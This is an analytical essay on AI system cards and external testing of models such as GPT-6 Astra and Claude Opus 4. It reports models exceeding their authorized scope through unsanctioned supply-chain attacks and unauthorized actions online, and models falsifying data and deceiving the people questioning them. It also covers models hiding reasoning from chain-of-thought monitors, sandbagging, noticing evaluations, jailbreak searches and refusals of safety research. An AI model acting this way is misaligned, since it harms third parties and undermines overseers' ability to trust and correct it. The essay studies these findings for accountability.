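| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | One or several exchanges | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Several exchanges | Internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Several exchanges in real time | iPhone app |

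OpenAI's list of 97 names does not show which phases each person took part in. Someone who joined only the first phase could not have tested images or seen how the model behaved over a long conversation, while someone who joined only the fourth used something close to the finished product, but in a version that answered only in audio.

It is just as hard to tell who tested which subject. Testers covered about a dozen subjects, including self-harm, copyright, impersonation and working out where a person is. OpenAI does not report how many people worked on each one or for how long. A chemist on the list may have tested the model's scientific knowledge, or may have worked only on conspiracy theories.

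The testers spoke 45 languages between them, but OpenAI doesn't state which ones they used in testing. For the classifier that catches unapproved voices, OpenAI publishes one score for English and one for all other languages together. To check whether GPT‑4o worked equally well for different speakers, it collected 27 human voice samples, all in English, from speakers in many countries. Neither test shows how well the safeguards work in Swahili, for example.

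The lack of a finding on a subject also does not show that the testers found no problems with it. OpenAI calls the risks it describes "illustrative, and non-exhaustive", so the testers may have found problems that the card leaves out.

The names of organizations can mislead in the same way. The GPT‑4o card is mainly about speech, but OpenAI explains in a footnote on the first page that the third-party assessments focus mostly on text and images. So the credits for METR and Apollo Research don't show that either tested the voice features that made GPT‑4o new.

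A reader can link each of the 97 people to the programme as a whole, but not to a phase, subject, language or finding. Usually only the testers could supply the missing details, but many have signed agreements that prevent it. Andrew White and Nathan Labenz did so for GPT‑4 by speaking publicly.

### Results missing from the card

Sometimes a developer names a tester but leaves out the results. In a one-sentence credit in the o1 card of 5 December 2024, OpenAI writes that the US and UK government institutes for AI safety evaluated "a version of the o1 model" before release, and that these evaluations are "not included in this report". The credit omits what the institutes tested, which version they used and what they found.

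The UK institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), posted the joint evaluation of o1 on 18 December, 13 days after the card, according to its dated list of publications. The results came late for readers of the card, but their publication weakens any suspicion that OpenAI had left out bad news.

OpenAI gives no reason for leaving them out. The institutes may not have finished writing up the work, or may have preferred to publish it themselves, as they had a month earlier with their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

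Because of the delay, anyone deciding on release day whether to rely on o1 had the names of two government institutes but none of their results. Anyone who reads only the card today could wrongly conclude that the institutes never published any. The credit was accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but readers can't tell from it whether results exist elsewhere.

### Two accounts of AISI's test of Astra

Both the developer and the tester published figures on AISI's test of GPT‑6 Astra, which allows a closer comparison. An accident at the institute led to the test. AISI disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet.

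AISI then built simulated exercises for Astra using a version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another. The testing model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, invented the replies of computers, websites and people. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install.

In the card, OpenAI gave a figure of 60 of 499 runs, which is 12 per cent. AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the card. That report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), put the rate at 29 per cent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives it more precisely as 29.2 per cent.

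The details suggest that the two percentages differ because AISI had changed the test, though someone who saw only the percentages might think OpenAI had published the more flattering one.

| | OpenAI's card | AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) | 29 per cent of runs |
| What counts | Malicious actions outside the exercise, not divided into stages | An attempt to deliver malicious code, the last of five stages |
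| Result with stricter instructions | 2 of 500 runs | 4 of 49 runs, in the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks |
| Earlier models | No comparison | GPT‑5.6 Sol, 6 per cent; GPT‑5.5, none |
| Cyber safeguards | Not mentioned | Off |
| Simulation | Early version | Revised to be more realistic |
| Version of Astra | Not identified | Not identified |

The clearest difference is in the simulation. Souly and colleagues write that early versions of the test, including those behind the card's results, had a problem with "simulation awareness", meaning the model may notice its surroundings are fake and behave differently. AISI gave the testing model simple tools so it would stop making mistakes in details such as file fingerprints. It also had the testing model replace a reply when Astra spotted an error in it, and allowed more turns to go back and correct mistakes.

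Astra's measured rate was higher in the revised test, but AISI changed several things together, and Souly and colleagues do not trace the increase to any one of them. Astra might attack more often when the surroundings seem real, which would be worrying, but the other changes might also explain the increase.

The scoring may have changed too. In AISI's report, an attack has five stages: researching an outside software project, writing and testing the malicious code, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and delivering the code. The 29 per cent covers only runs that reached the last stage. OpenAI lists several malicious actions in the card and then counts the runs with "this behavior", without defining how far a run had to go to count. If its 60 runs include some that stopped after creating a fake identity, the real gap between the two tests is larger than the difference between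 the percentages.

The results with stricter instructions are even easier to misread, because AISI ran the later version only on the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. In those scenarios, Astra had attempted to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs under the ordinary instructions. The apparent twentyfold increase, from two attacks in 500 runs (0.4 per cent) to four in 49 (about 8 per cent), therefore compares different sets of scenarios. If the other 90 scenarios had produced no attacks, the rate across all 100 would have been about 0.8 per cent (four in roughly 500 runs). AISI did not publish a figure for all 100, so the change is unknown.

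The instructions may also have differed. AISI's later version added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." OpenAI says only that the earlier change ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Souly and colleagues say they ran all their evaluations with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. These filters are designed to block this kind of activity, and the researchers think they would probably have stopped much of it. OpenAI doesn't mention this setting in its summary of the test, so a reader could take 12 per cent for the rate in the product with these filters on, when it was probably the rate for the model without them.

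AISI tested Astra before its public release, according to Help Net Security, but neither OpenAI nor AISI identifies the checkpoint or says whether the early and revised tests used the same one. A change in the model could account for part of the difference, though there is no published evidence of one.

### Better or worse than the previous model

AISI reports that in its revised test, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 29 per cent of runs, against 6 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Sol and none for GPT‑5.5, although AISI had tested GPT‑5.5 on fewer scenarios. This could change a reader's view of Astra, because OpenAI writes near the top of the card that Astra is better than Sol at "respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope".

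OpenAI had evidence for its claim from one of its own tests. It gave the models very hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target in the equipment around the exercise. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI warned that the test covered only two planted services and did not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

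Both sets of results can be correct. A model may have learned to leave an exercise's equipment alone and still be willing to deceive the maintainers of an outside software project. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, similarly argues that OpenAI's findings support the conclusion that Astra behaved better in the tested settings but don't establish that it will reliably stay within scope everywhere.

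AISI's comparison suggests that Astra may be worse than older models on one serious kind of behaviour. Without it, a reader of the card would probably treat the 12 per cent as a remaining weakness in a model that had improved overall. Astra also reasoned more often than the older models about whether its surroundings were simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase, but can't say how much.

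This does not show that OpenAI hid anything. It wrote in the card that AISI was running follow-up experiments, and neither account indicates that OpenAI had the later figures on 3 September. But the card is now out of date, because the change log lists no update to AISI's results, although OpenAI made its last September revision the day after AISI's report came out.

### Details and limits in the two accounts

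Small details can change how serious a finding looks. In the card, OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent) but sometimes went ahead (27 per cent) after receiving only automated messages. This sounds as if the model asked, got no answer and attacked anyway.

AISI published the reply Astra received whenever it asked a question, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", which is the default text in a common tool for testing agents. A human employee who asked to do something drastic and got that answer might also take it as a yes. But Astra sometimes noted in its chain of thought that the message was automated and then treated it as approval. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, Souly and colleagues found that Astra asked at least once in 82 per cent of runs and treated the reply as permission in 44 per cent. The 44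 per cent may not measure the same thing as OpenAI's 27 per cent.

OpenAI did pass on the main limits of AISI's work. It stated that AISI tested a narrow range of behaviour, so a reader of the card alone would not think that AISI had examined Astra's behaviour in general. It also warned that a model may act differently outside a simulation. OpenAI explained that if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

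AISI's report also gives reasons why the true danger could be higher or lower than 29 per cent suggests. Many runs ended while Astra was stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA or trying to get an email address, so longer runs might have produced more complete attacks. But AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, and most of them began with a long summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. The 29 per cent rate was measured under those conditions, so it would be wrong to apply it to ordinary use.

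The researchers also checked some of Astra's reasons for thinking its surroundings were fake. In one run, Astra dismissed a file fingerprint as artificial because it supposedly had 63 characters instead of 64, but it did have 64. Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that Astra may have been using the idea that it was in a simulation to justify an attack it would have made anyway. Readers can weigh that suggestion because the report includes the example.

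### A summary line and a full report

OpenAI reports the results of AISI's other alignment test in only one sentence, which says that AISI found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research and "very few" of it refusing to help. The test used scenarios that AISI had documented before, in which a model works as an assistant inside a simulated AI company.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes what appears to be the same family of tests, applied to four earlier models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT‑5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The report has no results for Astra, and AISI may have changed the method since, but it shows how much work and judgement can go into a statement such as "no instances".

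In each scenario, the model under test had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, and could sabotage the work by doing it badly. The researchers varied the research goal, the task, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. They also varied whether the model was changing itself or another AI, to test whether it would protect itself from being altered.

The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs as possible sabotage, but people read a subset of these and judged every run they read to be a false alarm. The finding therefore depends on how well the grader spotted suspicious runs and on what the reviewers counted as sabotage. A reader can't tell from the card how many of Astra's runs the grader flagged, or how many of those a person read.

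A reported percentage can depend on how outcomes are counted. When the model under test refused or became suspicious, the testing model could rewind the conversation and try another approach, so a single run might contain several conversations. Souly and colleagues counted outcomes in three ways: in the last conversation only, in any conversation, or as an average over all of them. If a model mentions being tested only in the first of two conversations, it counts as suspicious under the "any conversation" method but not under the "last conversation" method. If a summary gives one rate without the method, readers can't tell what was counted.

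The case study also makes the card's remark about refusals more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, especially research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. A model that refuses a task has little chance to sabotage it, so frequent refusals would weaken a finding of no sabotage. Since Astra seldom refused, it presumably did most of the tasks it could have sabotaged. A reader of the card alone might take the low refusal rate for a minor point about helpfulness.

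The case study also covers how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. When allowed to reason before acting, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. Without reasoning, the figures were 26.5 and 12.7 per cent. AISI had full access to the chains of thought of the Anthropic models but not of GPT‑5, so it had less evidence about whether GPT‑5 had recognised the tests.

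To check how realistic the setting was, the researchers showed the models pairs of transcripts, one from AISI's everyday use of a coding assistant and one from a simulation of similar work. The best model identified the simulation 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognize as tests. Souly and colleagues conclude that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. They offer the results as "initial evidence" against such behaviour in the early Opus 4.5, which is a weaker claim than "no instances" might suggest.

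The developer's summary and the tester's report sometimes agree. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the cybersecurity company Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which matches what OpenAI wrote in the card. Irregular also gave its opinion that criminal or hostile use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", and reported that the model barely improved on GPT‑5.6 Sol in tasks about evading detection, averaging 52 per cent compared with 51 per cent.

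A news story about a test can leave out as much as a system card. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT‑6.2 Astra, a later model, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, and the break-in took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That was presumably one of the faster runs, since the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also disclosed that it had made an error in setting up the network, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers on the outside.

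## Whether a credit shows how much access and time testers had

The conclusions a tester can draw about a model depend on which version the developer supplies, how much of its workings the tester can see, and how long the test lasts. The GPT‑6 Astra card's sections on outside organizations give some of these details, a few of which change what the results mean.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into a few broad kinds. With black-box access, a tester can send requests to a system and read the responses, but can't see how it works inside. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing a response), and train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box"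 access means information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as its training data, its code and the developer's own test results.

The table divides these kinds more finely, to match what developers describe in system cards.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | Whether a user could get a harmful response today | Whether the model or a separate filter stopped a request |
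| Automated access to a checkpoint | How a version behaves before release, over thousands of runs | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
| Grey-box access | Which safeguard blocked a request, and so where to look for weaknesses | Why the safeguard or the model made that decision |
| Visible chain of thought | Whether the model mentions being tested or plans to deceive | Anything the model does not write out |
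| Helpful-only model | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the safeguards work |
| Fine-tuning or weights | Whether further training brings back suppressed abilities; what the model represents internally | How the developer made its decisions |
| Internal documents and staff | Where a problem came from and how the developer responded to it | How the model behaves, unless the tester can also run it |

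The access testers need depends on what they are measuring, and more is not always better. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra and two versions with safeguards because it wanted to measure both what the model could do and what it would refuse. According to OpenAI, one version with safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, rates that could not have been measured on a helpful-only model.

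Refusals can also distort measurements of a model's ability. On the laboratory questions that Gryphon Scientific helped to write, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the warning threshold of 80 per cent. It had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two. A tester with access only to the ordinary product might report the lower score and mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge.

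### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues' main argument is that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the requests a model might receive. Black-box testing can therefore prove that a failure exists, but not that there are none. It also keeps the tester from examining the system's parts separately. If a filter blocks every dangerous response, the tester can't tell whether the model would be safe without it.

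They give the example of a model that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester would pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If the answers match, the tester has learned only that those questions produced no flattery. A white-box tester could check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model has no basis for this flattery, which is much stronger evidence that it doesn't flatter users this way.

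Testers who can fine-tune a finished model, that is, train it a little further, can also find out whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The distinction matters most if the weights might leak or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

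Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access, although their argument does not depend on who makes it. Developers often object that white-box access could lead to leaks of valuable or dangerous models. The researchers reply that testers could work through restricted software or in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

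Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to black-box testing. They treat it as the minimum access any auditor should have, and say it protects trade secrets, costs less, and works on any system however the developer built it. An auditor who sees a system give a discriminatory answer can also be certain that the system produced it, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. They think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary.

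The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show some things, such as whether a developer followed good practice, and that auditors will often need some additional access. They also treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor states a claim, such as "this software treats men and women alike", decides how much risk of error to accept, and works out what evidence would be enough to reject it.

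That approach suits their case study, a New York City law on bias in automated hiring tools, because hiring software does not normally detect an audit and behave better during it. If a model might do that, sending it more requests of the same kind will make the measured rate more precise without showing whether the rate applies outside the test.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading private model that went beyond black-box access and limited documentation. The Astra card describes giving outsiders a helpful-only model, visible chains of thought and feedback from filters, a clear advance. It does not describe any outsider fine-tuning Astra or examining its weights or activations.

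### Apollo's three days with Astra

Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage with a large number of runs in six simulated environments. OpenAI reports that Apollo had three days in total, and that for two of them it had high-throughput access to a checkpoint with a visible chain of thought. OpenAI calls the checkpoint "near-final" and "representative".

The card gives detailed results for only one of the six, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra had to label data and sometimes falsified the labels. In a control version, the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. The table adds an approximate 95 per cent interval to each result, the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the number of cases Apollo saw.

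| Model and instructions | Runs with false labels | Rate | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, baseline | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17 per cent | 0.10 to 0.27 per cent |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36 per cent | 27 to 46 per cent |
| Astra, harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0 per cent | 0 to 0.015 per cent |

The last interval needs a different calculation, because a count of zero does not mean the underlying rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.015 per cent for 20,000 runs. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one false label.

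Apollo ran Sol only 100 times, so Sol's rate is imprecise, but the gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance. Even if Sol's true rate were at the bottom of its interval and Astra's at the top of its own, Sol would still falsify labels about 100 times as often as Astra.

High-throughput access helped Apollo detect a rare behaviour. In 10,000 runs, it found that Astra sometimes falsified data. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no false labels, and could then have said only that the rate was probably below 3 per cent. Apollo could also question the model afterwards, and in some of these follow-ups Astra repeated the false claims to a human or held back corrections.

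Apollo saw no cases in the 20,000 control runs, though the baseline rate would have produced about 34. Explaining the harm apparently changed what Astra did. This could mean that Astra avoids falsifying data when it understands the consequences, or that the explanation made the test of its honesty more obvious.

### Why Apollo discounts its own low rates

OpenAI reports that Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's "alignment or misalignment". Apollo cites the short testing period and evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. At the second-highest reasoning setting the section names, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT‑5.5. At the highest, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent.

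The intervals in the table account for chance variation between runs of the same test, but not for the possibility that Astra behaves differently when it doesn't detect a test.

A rough calculation suggests that the awareness Astra expressed could explain little of the gap between its rate and Sol's. Suppose that Astra mentioned being tested in the same 41 to 51 per cent of runs on the labelling task, and never falsified a label in those runs. All 17 cases would then come from the other 4,900 to 5,900 runs, a rate of about 0.3 per cent. That is nearly double the published figure but far below Sol's 36 per cent.

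The more serious difficulty is that a model can recognize a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. By examining the model's activations, Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model expressed. If Astra also recognizes tests without mentioning it, then it was aware in some of the runs where it seemed unaware, and Apollo had no way to count those runs.

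Direct evidence also shows that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of an earlier model, o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks. Testers can run this experiment only if they can edit the chain of thought as well as read it. The Astra card does not mention a similar experiment by Apollo on Astra.

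Reading Astra's chain of thought may also reveal less than reading an older model's. OpenAI tested how well its models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. In another test, OpenAI told both models to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's cases and nearly all of Sol's. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than it was for Sol, though these tests don't show that Astra hid anything from Apollo, because it was following instructions in both.

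According to the card, Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT‑5.5 because it could not see any of Sol's chain of thought. If Astra recognized the labelling task as a test far more often than Sol did, some of the difference between 0.17 and 36 per cent could reflect better test-spotting instead of greater honesty. Apollo would have needed to see both models' reasoning to check this.

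OpenAI had that access and used it in its own test. It replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from its staff with each model and counted serious misbehaviour. It then repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed signs of awareness. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases than Sol. This doesn't rule out unspoken awareness, but Apollo could not make this kind of check on its own results.

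It is unclear what Apollo had seen of Sol before. The news site Forkast reported that in an earlier test for OpenAI, Apollo found that Sol expressed awareness of alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, against 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT‑5.5. Such a count would normally require access to the model's reasoning, so Apollo may have had that access then and lost it, or OpenAI may have done the counting. The 16 per cent figure can't simply replace the missing comparison, because the two tests gave very different figures for GPT‑5.5 (43 and 27.7 per cent).

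Apollo's caution applies to critics of OpenAI as well as to its supporters. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, lists the 0.17 per cent figure among external findings that it calls "strong evidence of misalignment". The 17 runs do show that Astra can falsify data without being told to. But Apollo declined to draw a conclusion about the model's alignment in either direction, so its name should not be used to support one.

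### Four firms and no jailbreaks

The four unnamed red-teaming firms in the Astra card looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to help with something its safeguards should block. According to OpenAI, none found one that met the company's criteria.

OpenAI gave the firms "controlled grey-box access" through a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. This is an advantage over the ordinary product, because a tester who knows that a request got past the model but not the final filter can concentrate on the filter. However, Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. OpenAI does not mention giving the firms such access, so a reader who knows the term from research could overestimate what the firms could see.

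Under these criteria, OpenAI first judged how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked across its policies, and then how much of the model's ability survived, since some jailbreaks also make a model less competent. For cybersecurity, it measured the remaining ability with a test in which the model turns known software flaws into working attacks. A jailbreak that produced one harmful answer might therefore not count. This is a sensible way to identify the most dangerous jailbreaks, but "no jailbreaks that met these criteria" is a much narrower finding than "no jailbreaks".

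Several details that a reader would need in order to judge the result are missing:

- the names of the firms;
- how many people took part and how many hours they spent;
- how many attacks they tried, and how they divided them between biology and cybersecurity;
- how much forbidden help a jailbreak had to unlock, and how much ability the model could lose, before OpenAI stopped counting it;
- how many attacks partly succeeded;
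- which version of Astra the firms tested, and whether OpenAI repaired weaknesses while they were still working.

The number of attempts is probably the most important omission. By the same calculation as for Apollo's control runs, no successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3 per cent, and no successes in 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because red-teamers learn from each failure and so their attempts are not independent. But without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell how serious the search was.

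OpenAI gives more detail about the effort behind its own red-teaming. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of chip, not counting the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks. Much of the internal work was done with access to Astra's chain of thought and the written policies behind the safeguards. OpenAI says this access makes jailbreaks easier to find. The internal searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

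Even with the same access, the firms might not have found the same weaknesses, because OpenAI may have used a less strict standard for its internal findings and the firms may have tested Astra after the repairs. Still, the people with more access reported successes and those with less reported none that counted, so the firms' result seems better evidence about attackers with limited information than about whether serious weaknesses exist. OpenAI expects that some broadly effective jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this type.

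Apollo's result sounds less reassuring, but it is easier to assess because the section names the tester and gives the length of the test, the number of runs on the main task and Apollo's own reasons for caution. The section on the four firms has none of these details, so readers have less reason to rely on its clean result.

### Days, hours and unfinished tests

The Astra card gives the length of the test only for Apollo. OpenAI refers to "a limited amount of testing time" for the UK AI Security Institute's work on monitorability but doesn't give the number of days. The card gives no duration for the tests by SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan or the four firms.

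Lack of time limited what the institute could conclude. It found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This could make Astra harder to monitor. But the institute did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent working through tasks in many steps, so it could not determine how easily Astra would escape monitoring in practice. Those tests might also have shown whether Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read in the later steps of a task, as early signs suggested.

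The institute also had a problem with access. OpenAI's ordinary interface for developers provides summaries of the model's reasoning, not the full text. In long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing, which testers who could see only the full reasoning would not have noticed. The institute warned that missing summaries could undermine any monitoring that relied on them if the problem continued after release.

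The number of days is only a rough measure. In its three days, Apollo completed 30,000 runs of Astra on the labelling task alone, or more than 400 an hour around the clock, so the short window evidently did not prevent it from collecting plenty of data. The time limit more likely restricted the slower work of reading transcripts, designing more realistic scenarios and investigating surprises, which would also help most with evaluation awareness.

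The model itself needs time to complete long tasks. When OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a web browser in a controlled setting, it took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Those 41 hours would fill more than half of a three-day test. An outside tester could run several attempts at once, but would have little time to change the method and try again, and a tester who stopped after a day would have missed both successes.

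## Whether a credit shows that the testers changed anything

Outside testers influence a model when the developer acts differently because of what they found. A reader can check this in four steps. First, the tester reported a specific problem in a specific version. Second, the developer changed the model, the safeguards or its own tests because of that report. Third, somebody tested the changed version to see whether the problem remained. Fourth, the people who approved the release took the finding into account, whether they delayed the model, restricted it or went ahead anyway.

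The hardest part is usually establishing that the testers caused a change, because the developer may already have known about the problem or planned the same fix for other reasons. Testing can also be useful without changing anything, since a tester who looks hard for a problem and doesn't find one may have given the developer a good reason to release the model.

### The standard wording

OpenAI thanked the GPT‑4o testers, who "informed our risk assessments as well as the System Card output". It had already used the same phrase in the acknowledgments of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and, for GPT‑4V, in *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors*, although the models had different abilities and risks.

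"Informed" could describe a tester whose report led OpenAI to retrain the model or one whose report a staff member read and set aside. The phrase doesn't identify a finding or a fix, and new information can be considered in a risk assessment without changing its conclusion. "The System Card output" is slightly more definite, since it implies that the testers' work affected what OpenAI wrote about the model, though not necessarily the model itself.

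OpenAI also describes a modest role for more formal outside testing. In 2025 it wrote that independent evaluations "supplement" the ones it conducts under its Preparedness Framework. That wording allows an outside result to add to the evidence for a release decision, but doesn't suggest that the decision has to depend on it.

### The imitated voice in GPT‑4o

OpenAI has published more about what followed GPT‑4o's imitation of a voice than about most other findings. Ahmad and colleagues write that data from the red-teaming then "informed the development of robust mitigations and evaluations" for detecting the wrong voice. "Informed" is the familiar verb, but here it connects a specific problem to specific safeguards, the training on approved voices and the output classifier.

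OpenAI based the classifier's perfect score on three kinds of recording: other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and a selection of human voices. It doesn't give the number of recordings with the score, so readers can't judge how reliable the result is.

The score also measures detection, so it doesn't show whether the model now imitates users less often. For some other problems, OpenAI published results from before and after its changes. One test checked whether GPT‑4o would refuse to guess things like a speaker's intelligence, and would answer cautiously when asked about an accent. An early version behaved correctly 60 per cent of the time and the deployed version 84 per cent. OpenAI published no such comparison for voice imitation. The training may have made imitation much rarer, or nearly all the protection may come from the classifier.

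The last group of outside testers could have retested the fix, because they used near-final versions through the iPhone app. But in its account of the problem, OpenAI doesn't say whether the classifier was already running by then, or whether anyone tried to reproduce the imitation. The only results are from OpenAI's own tests.

The finding's effect on the release is also unclear. OpenAI's rules at the time barred it from deploying a model that still scored "high" after safeguards in any of four categories: cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. Imitating a user's voice did not clearly fit any of them, so the rules gave no obvious formal basis for stopping the release over this finding. OpenAI may have held the voice feature back until the classifier was ready, but it doesn't describe doing so.

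OpenAI listed some other findings from the same programme among the limitations it was still working on. Testers noticed, for instance, that GPT‑4o spoke some languages with a non-native accent, and there was anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened its safeguards.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a much blunter outside finding. It quotes Apollo Research's summary of its tests for sabotage and deception on an early checkpoint. Apollo found that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

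The wording is as strong as critics of the model have suggested, but Apollo was advising against an early checkpoint and was concerned about situations where deception would help the model achieve a goal. Apollo also believed the checkpoint was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, and found it worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

Anthropic replied that it had largely seen the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most, but not all, of this behaviour to the checkpoint's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts (the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts). Some early versions would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic changed the training several times and restored a dataset it had accidentally left out. It believes these changes largely solved the problem.

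Anthropic also criticised Apollo's tests because most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and some had obviously artificial details, such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co." But Anthropic called the increase in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

This is much better evidence than a name in a list. A reader can see what Apollo found and what Anthropic changed, but not whether Apollo's report caused the change. Since Anthropic had made similar observations, it would probably have dealt with the obedience problem anyway. Apollo may have made the work more urgent or helped show how serious the problem was, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

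The larger gap is that Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believes Claude Opus 4 now behaves roughly like other released models in such situations, based on similar scenarios it explored with its own automated tool, among other evidence. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive this advice and then not hire it again for the final version. The contributor liked the card overall and thought companies that admitted less were far worse.

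*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, from the discussion site LessWrong, gives a more technical reason for a second test. When an audit turns up many easy problems, auditors have little time for difficult ones, and an obvious flaw can hide a subtler one. Some of the deception that looked like obedience to a bad prompt may have had another cause. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have helped settle this. If the deception had dropped to the level of earlier models after Anthropic fixed the obedience problem, that would have meant obedience was probably the cause, while a rate that stayed high would have pointed to something else. The writer still thought the release was quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

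Anthropic released a later version than the one Apollo had advised against, so the release was not a simple rejection of the advice. It is harder to assess whether Anthropic followed the advice on internal deployment, because in its reply to Apollo's findings it does not mention whether it restricted its own staff's use of the checkpoint.

### Recommendations on gpt-oss

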